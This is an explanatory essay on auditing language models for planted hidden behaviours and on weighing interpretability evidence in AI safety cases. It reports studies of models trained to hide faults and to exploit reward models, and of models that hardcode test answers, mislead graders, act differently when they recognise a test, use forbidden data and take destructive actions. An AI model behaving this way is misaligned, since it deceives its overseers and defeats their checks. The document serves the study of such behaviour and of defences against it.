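The researchers trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model, each to show one of 14 behaviours. Some versions flatter every user, some invent citations about AI safety, and some subtly favour Russia's interests when they discuss policy. The researchers made four versions for each behaviour by combining two ways of planting it with two ways of hiding it. They planted it with either 3,000 conversations that demonstrate the behaviour or 40,000 invented documents that describe it. To hide it, they trained the model on replies that revealed nothing in response to probing questions. The tougher version of this training also penalised confessions.

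The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, an agent that chose its own questions and used the answers to decide what to try next. It could always chat with the target model, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it had one additional tool. It ended each run with ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them described the hidden behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the agent 16 times on each model in each configuration.

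| Tool added to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Continuing a reply that the auditor has begun, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without the helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Records of conversations from another automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

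The three best tools put the target model in situations where its training to conceal the behaviour may not apply, such as continuing text outside the chat format. None of them examines the target's internals. The helper model writes many varied prompts, runs the target on all of them and returns the results.

Most of the improvement to 58.0% came from the half of the models trained with documents, on which text completion succeeded in 86.6% of runs with the weaker concealment training and 82.6% with the stronger. Each of the four groups contains 14 models, so the models trained with conversations must have averaged about 31%. Text completion probably works so well on the document-trained models because they were trained on thousands of documents about their own fault and can easily generate another. A model that developed a fault by accident is unlikely to have been trained on a description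 of it.

Five of the tools read or changed the target's activations: SAEs, two kinds of steering, the logit lens (which converts activations from a middle layer into predictions of the next word) and activation oracles (language models trained to answer questions about activations). On models trained with documents and the weaker concealment, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the two groups with stronger concealment, they lowered it by 3.5 and 3.8 percentage points.

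SAEs gave little benefit in any of the four groups, though they helped in individual cases. One model was sceptical of AI regulation whenever a user mentioned specific legislation. The agent identified this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with SAEs, which showed features for AI governance and criticism of government. But activation oracles succeeded in 14 runs, and two of the tools that don't use activations succeeded in 15.

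Sheshadri and colleagues did not test any input attribution method, so their benchmark is not evidence for or against attribution as an audit tool. The omission is understandable because attribution explains an output that someone already has, while the auditor's main problem is finding a prompt that reveals the fault. The tests of planted triggers in image classifiers had the same limitation. Attribution might still help later in an audit. One of the planted behaviours was to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Once an auditor had a suspiciously positive reply, scores for the words in the prompt might have pointed to the user's employer.

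### From evidence to a correct answer

While developing the tools, the researchers checked whether their outputs contained information about the hidden behaviour. Some tools did well on this check but did not help the agent, a problem the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

Part of the gap arose because the agent used the tools badly. It never tried plain text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. When it could write the start of the target's reply, it often chose words the target would probably have produced anyway.

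Other tools distracted the agent. Steering towards honesty made models report faults they did not have, and the agent followed these false leads. When it had records from the other automated auditor, it questioned the target about a third as often. It then found an excessive concern for animal welfare in 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60 of 64 with chat alone.

The agent also failed to form the right hypothesis from good evidence. One model faked solutions to impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. SAEs showed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, a strong clue, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and did not look for this kind of cheating.

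A developer who relies on an audit therefore needs to know how often the whole procedure, including the investigator, succeeds, not just whether the tool displays relevant information. The figures may underestimate what is now possible, because Haiku 4.5 was a small model even in 2025 and a more capable agent might use the same tools better.

### The hidden-objective game

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes an earlier exercise in which human auditors did better, but they had an advantage that AuditBench's agent lacked. The target was a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a hidden aim of doing whatever reward models, the networks that grade responses during training, score highly. The researchers invented 52 flaws in reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, taught the target about them, and trained it to exploit 47. It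 then exploited others without specific training, which suggests that it had learned the general aim. The researchers also trained it not to admit its reasons.

Four teams who didn't know any of this investigated the model. The three with access to the training data found the aim, and the fourth, without access, did not.

The fastest success took one researcher 90 minutes with SAEs. The researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours, looked at which features were active and found one for flaws in reward models. The training examples that activated this feature led the researcher to the documents about the 52 flaws. Anthropic later found the documents equally well by using the same sentence as a query in an ordinary semantic search of the training data, so the SAE result is weaker evidence than it first seemed that SAEs can extract knowledge a model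 is hiding.

A second comparison was more favourable to SAEs. Searching the training data for text similar to an omelette recipe with chocolate in it only returns more recipes. When the model wrote such a recipe, the active SAE features included some for flaws in reward models. The researchers then switched these features on and off and found that they were partly responsible for the chocolate, which neither the search nor the feature activations alone had shown.

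This success depended on the SAE's training data. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) repeated the audit with an automated agent and an SAE trained only on general text. The SAE no longer reliably improved the results. It still showed features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not for the idea of a flawed reward model.

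Their own tool, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), did help. One copy of the language model turns an activation h into a written description, and another turns the description back into an activation ĥ. Training minimises the squared distance ‖h − ĥ‖², so the text has to carry information about the activation. But the objective doesn't directly reward true statements, and the descriptions often include invented details. With an NLA, the agent could identify the hidden aim without access to training data, partly because the NLA began as a copy of the target and so already had its knowledge. The choice of layer also mattered, since descriptions from a later layer mentioned specific habits but not reward models.

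### Internal evidence in release assessments

Developers now use some of these methods on models they are about to release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a document describing the model and its safety tests, was the first in which the company used mechanistic methods. The main concern was that good test results might not carry over to ordinary use, because the model often wrote that it was being tested, and models rarely do anything harmful after writing this. The model might also recognise a test without mentioning it, so discarding the transcripts in which it mentioned one would not solve the problem.

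The researchers compared an early version of the model with the final one. On tests that tempt a model to misbehave, several features for fake or fictional content had become much more active during training. They then collected 14 directions that might represent the model recognizing that it is being tested. Ten were SAE features, and the other four came from subtracting the activations for one prompt from those for another, such as "The following is a real scenario" from "The following is a fictional scenario". They steered the model away from each direction in turn and repeated the tests.

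| Test | Model mentioned a test | Harmful actions, unmodified | Harmful actions, direction suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 invented temptations | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 9% |
| 50 chances to sabotage research | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Any sufficiently strong steering might damage a model's judgement, so the researchers also steered along ten random SAE features at the same strength as the chosen ones. The random features produced no harmful actions in the invented temptations. This control suits the SAE features but is less exact for the four directions made from pairs of prompts, because those had different strengths.

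Anthropic also measured the features' activity without steering, in 1,000 responses from an earlier version of the model. This activity only weakly predicted which responses would be harmful. Anthropic could not rule out that some directions combined recognition of a test with a tendency to behave well, in which case suppressing them would remove both.

According to the card, recognising tests explains some but not all of the model's good behaviour. Even with suppression, Sonnet 4.5 took harmful actions less often than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, whose rates were about 11% on the invented temptations and over 40% on research sabotage. This comparison supports the claim that the new model is no worse than the old one, which is weaker than the claim that it is safe.

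NLAs provided further evidence in the 2026 audits. When a rigged tool returned 492 for an arithmetic problem, Claude Opus 4.6 reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked this with an attribution graph, which uses gradients to estimate how SAE features affect an output and each other. In the graph, an earlier answer ending in 91 outweighed the tool's result. This agreement is informative because the two methods work so differently. But the graph contains estimates, so the explanation would be stronger if someone had also changed the early answer inside the model and rerun it.

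Another check changed only the input. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply began. One prompt contained the word "vodka", an apparent cause, but the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced it with "champagne". If an attribution method had scored "vodka" highest, this test would have been a good reason not to accept that explanation. The researchers eventually found training examples with prompts translated into English and replies still in the original language.

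A finding about Claude Mythos Preview had less direct support. The model used a macro despite an instruction not to, then added a variable stating that it had not used one. The NLA descriptions referred to misleading a grader. To test whether NLAs can detect this kind of reasoning, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number while the prompt said that even numbers earned a reward. The model usually gave an even number. They then changed "reward" to "penalty" in its NLA description, converted the edit into a steering direction and applied it to the model. Odd answers became more common. This is good evidence that the method can identify beliefs that affect a model's answers, but it doesn't confirm the claim about the macro, which concerned a different model.

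NLAs also detected signs that Opus 4.6 recognised it was being tested in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 tests, including seven tests in which the model never mentioned being tested. Since nobody can directly observe whether a model recognises a test, the researchers checked that the share of transcripts with these signs changed as expected. It was higher on tests than in most ordinary use, rose and fell with steering, and tended to fall when they made prompts more realistic. They warn that this share is useful for comparisons but doesn't give the true rate of recognition. For example, on a test that tempts the model to commit blackmail, it was lower than the rate at which the model openly mentioned a test.

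### The most recent system cards

*An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* (Yalvaçer) reports that Anthropic also suppressed internal signs of test recognition when it assessed Mythos Preview. In the June 2026 card for Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and that internal analyses indicated it was aware they were transgressive. Such awareness would rule out an innocent mistake, but it would not by itself show what caused the actions.

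The latest release, on 9 November 2026, was Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. In the assessment, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed transcripts of automated audits, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10 for the model's recognition that it was being tested. A score of 6 or more means that internal evidence linked this recognition to the model's behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1.

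cheema objects that the card hardly estimates how the recognition changed the model's behaviour, or by how much. The objection is fair, because a judge can connect an internal sign to a choice without anyone having tested whether the choice depends on it. If the model would have acted the same way anyway, 43% is no reason to distrust the test results. If not, it could be a serious problem.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports an outside experiment that measured the effect of adding one sentence to the input, which required no access to activations. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs on a task that gave it the opportunity, but in 7% when the added sentence said that the task was part of a benchmark. The same sentence reduced Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. The experiment covered one task and took a couple of days, so the exact numbers don't mean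 much, but the difference between the models is large.

### How a safety case uses evidence

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a stated use. Industries such as nuclear power and railways have long used safety cases. A common format separates the claim, the evidence for it, and the argument for why the evidence supports the claim.

Suppose a developer claims that a model will delete incriminating files in fewer than 3% of the situations where it has a reason to, because it deleted none in 100 test scenarios. If the true rate were r, the chance of seeing no deletions would be (1 − r)¹⁰⁰, which is about 5% when r is 3%. The developer can therefore rule out higher rates with roughly 95% confidence, provided that the scenarios are a random sample of real situations and the model treats them as real. If the model recognises them as tests, an accurate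 count of zero deletions no longer supports the claim.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a similar structure. Its section on misaligned models in high-stakes settings makes eight main claims. One of these, that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, rests on four narrower claims about earlier models, adversarial training experiments, the training of the current models and their alignment assessment. The report lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. Results from internal methods are therefore both evidence about the model and a check on whether the tests of its behaviour are valid.

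Later release documents refer to this argument. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 cites the report for its judgement that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is low. In the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, also from September, Anthropic had raised the assessment from "very low" to "low", attributing the change to greater uncertainty after it disclosed incidents involving models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees that the risk from the November models is still low.

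### Which evidence supports which claim

The table shows how input attribution and interventions bear on five claims that a safety case might include. The interventions include changes to the input and inside the model.

| Claim | Input attribution | Intervention | What neither establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| These inputs drove this output | Gives a shortlist of inputs, relative to a stated baseline | Measures how the output changes when someone changes an input | That the same inputs matter in other prompts |
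| This attribute is not used on these inputs | Gives weak support, since effects can cancel or pass through a related feature | Supports the claim if changing the attribute and its likely proxies leaves the output the same | That the model ignores the attribute on other inputs |
| This component is necessary | Gives no direct support, since the scores are for inputs | Supports the claim if ablating the component removes the behaviour, for a stated replacement value | That the component is necessary for other prompts |
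| No hidden trigger exists | Can help locate a trigger once someone has an input that contains it | Can confirm that a suspected trigger or feature causes the behaviour | That no trigger exists |
| Test behaviour carries over to deployment | Can suggest which words mark a prompt as a test | Shows whether behaviour changes without those words or without internal signs of recognition | How the model behaves in situations unlike any test |

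The first two claims are limited to particular inputs, so careful interventions can support them well. The claim about necessity is also testable, but it is a poor guide to what a component normally does. In GPT-2, for example, the Name Movers normally supply the name, even though the model can still produce it without them.

The claim that no trigger exists is much harder to support, because an audit that finds nothing may simply have missed it. Suppose an auditor initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden fault. If an audit finds such faults 58% of the time and never raises a false alarm, finding nothing reduces the chance to

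0.1 × 0.42 / (0.1 × 0.42 + 0.9) ≈ 4.5%

If the audit's success rate were 22.2%, the average across tools for the hardest group of models in AuditBench, finding nothing would lower the probability of a hidden behaviour only to 8.0%. A second audit with the 58% rate that also found nothing would lower it from 4.5% to 1.9%, but only if the two audits' failures were independent, which is unlikely if they use similar methods. Some faults are consistently harder to find. With chat alone, AuditBench's agent nearly always found the concern for animal welfare but found excessive deference to users in only 17 of 64 runs. Repeating the same audit is therefore less useful than trying a different kind.

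### How much to rely on internal evidence

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that developers should use interpretability to examine models much as doctors use brain scans. He compared it to a test set, the examples researchers keep out of training so they can measure performance fairly. Training might teach a model only to appear safe, so a check that played no part in training is valuable. For the same reason, he warned against training models directly on the results. His goal was for interpretability to reliably detect most problems by 2027.

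Neel Nanda, who leads a mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, is more pessimistic. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), he argues that neither interpretability nor behavioural tests are likely to provide high confidence that an advanced model is not deceptive. Current methods leave part of a model's activity unexplained, so a researcher who finds no sign of deception can't be sure there is none. He still recommends interpretability as one of several safeguards, because different methods may miss different things.

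Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott go further in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They argue that large models are complex systems, like brains or the weather, and that there may be no short account of how their parts produce their behaviour. They think researchers should instead start with patterns across the whole network that correspond to ideas such as honesty, and learn to detect and control those patterns.

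The published results fit Nanda's position best. AuditBench's internal tools were far from reliable, even on models with planted faults. But the Sonnet 4.5 assessment revealed a possible weakness in the behavioural tests that the model's answers alone might not have shown, and it did this without a complete account of the mechanism. It used directions derived from pairs of prompts, which is close to the approach Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer. That approach has its own failures, since steering towards honesty was the least successful tool in AuditBench.

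### A conflict as an objection

When two explanations conflict, a safety case should record the conflict as an objection to a specific claim and describe what would answer that objection. Averaging the two results or choosing the more convenient one would hide the conflict.

In one scenario from the Sonnet 4.5 card, the model has to train a content filter and finds user data marked "Do Not Use". Normally it leaves the data alone. When the researchers suppressed the feature for fake or suspicious content, the model used the data while acknowledging that this broke the rules. Suppose a developer claims that the model obeys such labels in deployment, and cites an attribution method that scores the label highest in the prompt. The suppression result counts against this claim because it suggests that the model's obedience depends on treating the situation as fake.

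Both results could be correct. If refusal requires both the label and an internal representation that the input is probably a test, removing either would stop the refusal. Alternatively, the label alone might be enough, and the steering might have damaged the model's judgement. Or the label might score highly only because it is conspicuous.

The developer can test these explanations by writing four versions of the prompt, with and without the label and with and without the signs of a test. If the label is enough, the model should refuse in both versions that contain it. If refusal also depends on detecting a test, the model should refuse only in the version with both. The versions without the label show whether it would refuse anyway. The developer should repeat this for many scenarios.

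If the model still refuses reliably when the signs of a test are removed, the developer has a good answer to the objection for scenarios of this kind. If it doesn't, the developer has to withdraw the claim or limit it to situations that the model recognises as tests, and a claim limited in that way would be useless for deployment. The result may also be unclear, because removing every sign of a test is difficult. In the NLA experiments, making prompts more realistic often reduced the signs that the model recognised a test, but did not always eliminate them.

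An objection without a good answer should stay in the safety case and lower confidence in every claim that depends on it. The developer can then rely more on protections that work even if the model misbehaves, such as blocking access to restricted data or having people approve its use. The developer also needs evidence that these protections work. Anthropic makes claims about such protections in its risk report, but says only that they are "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm from unknown and pervasive misalignment.
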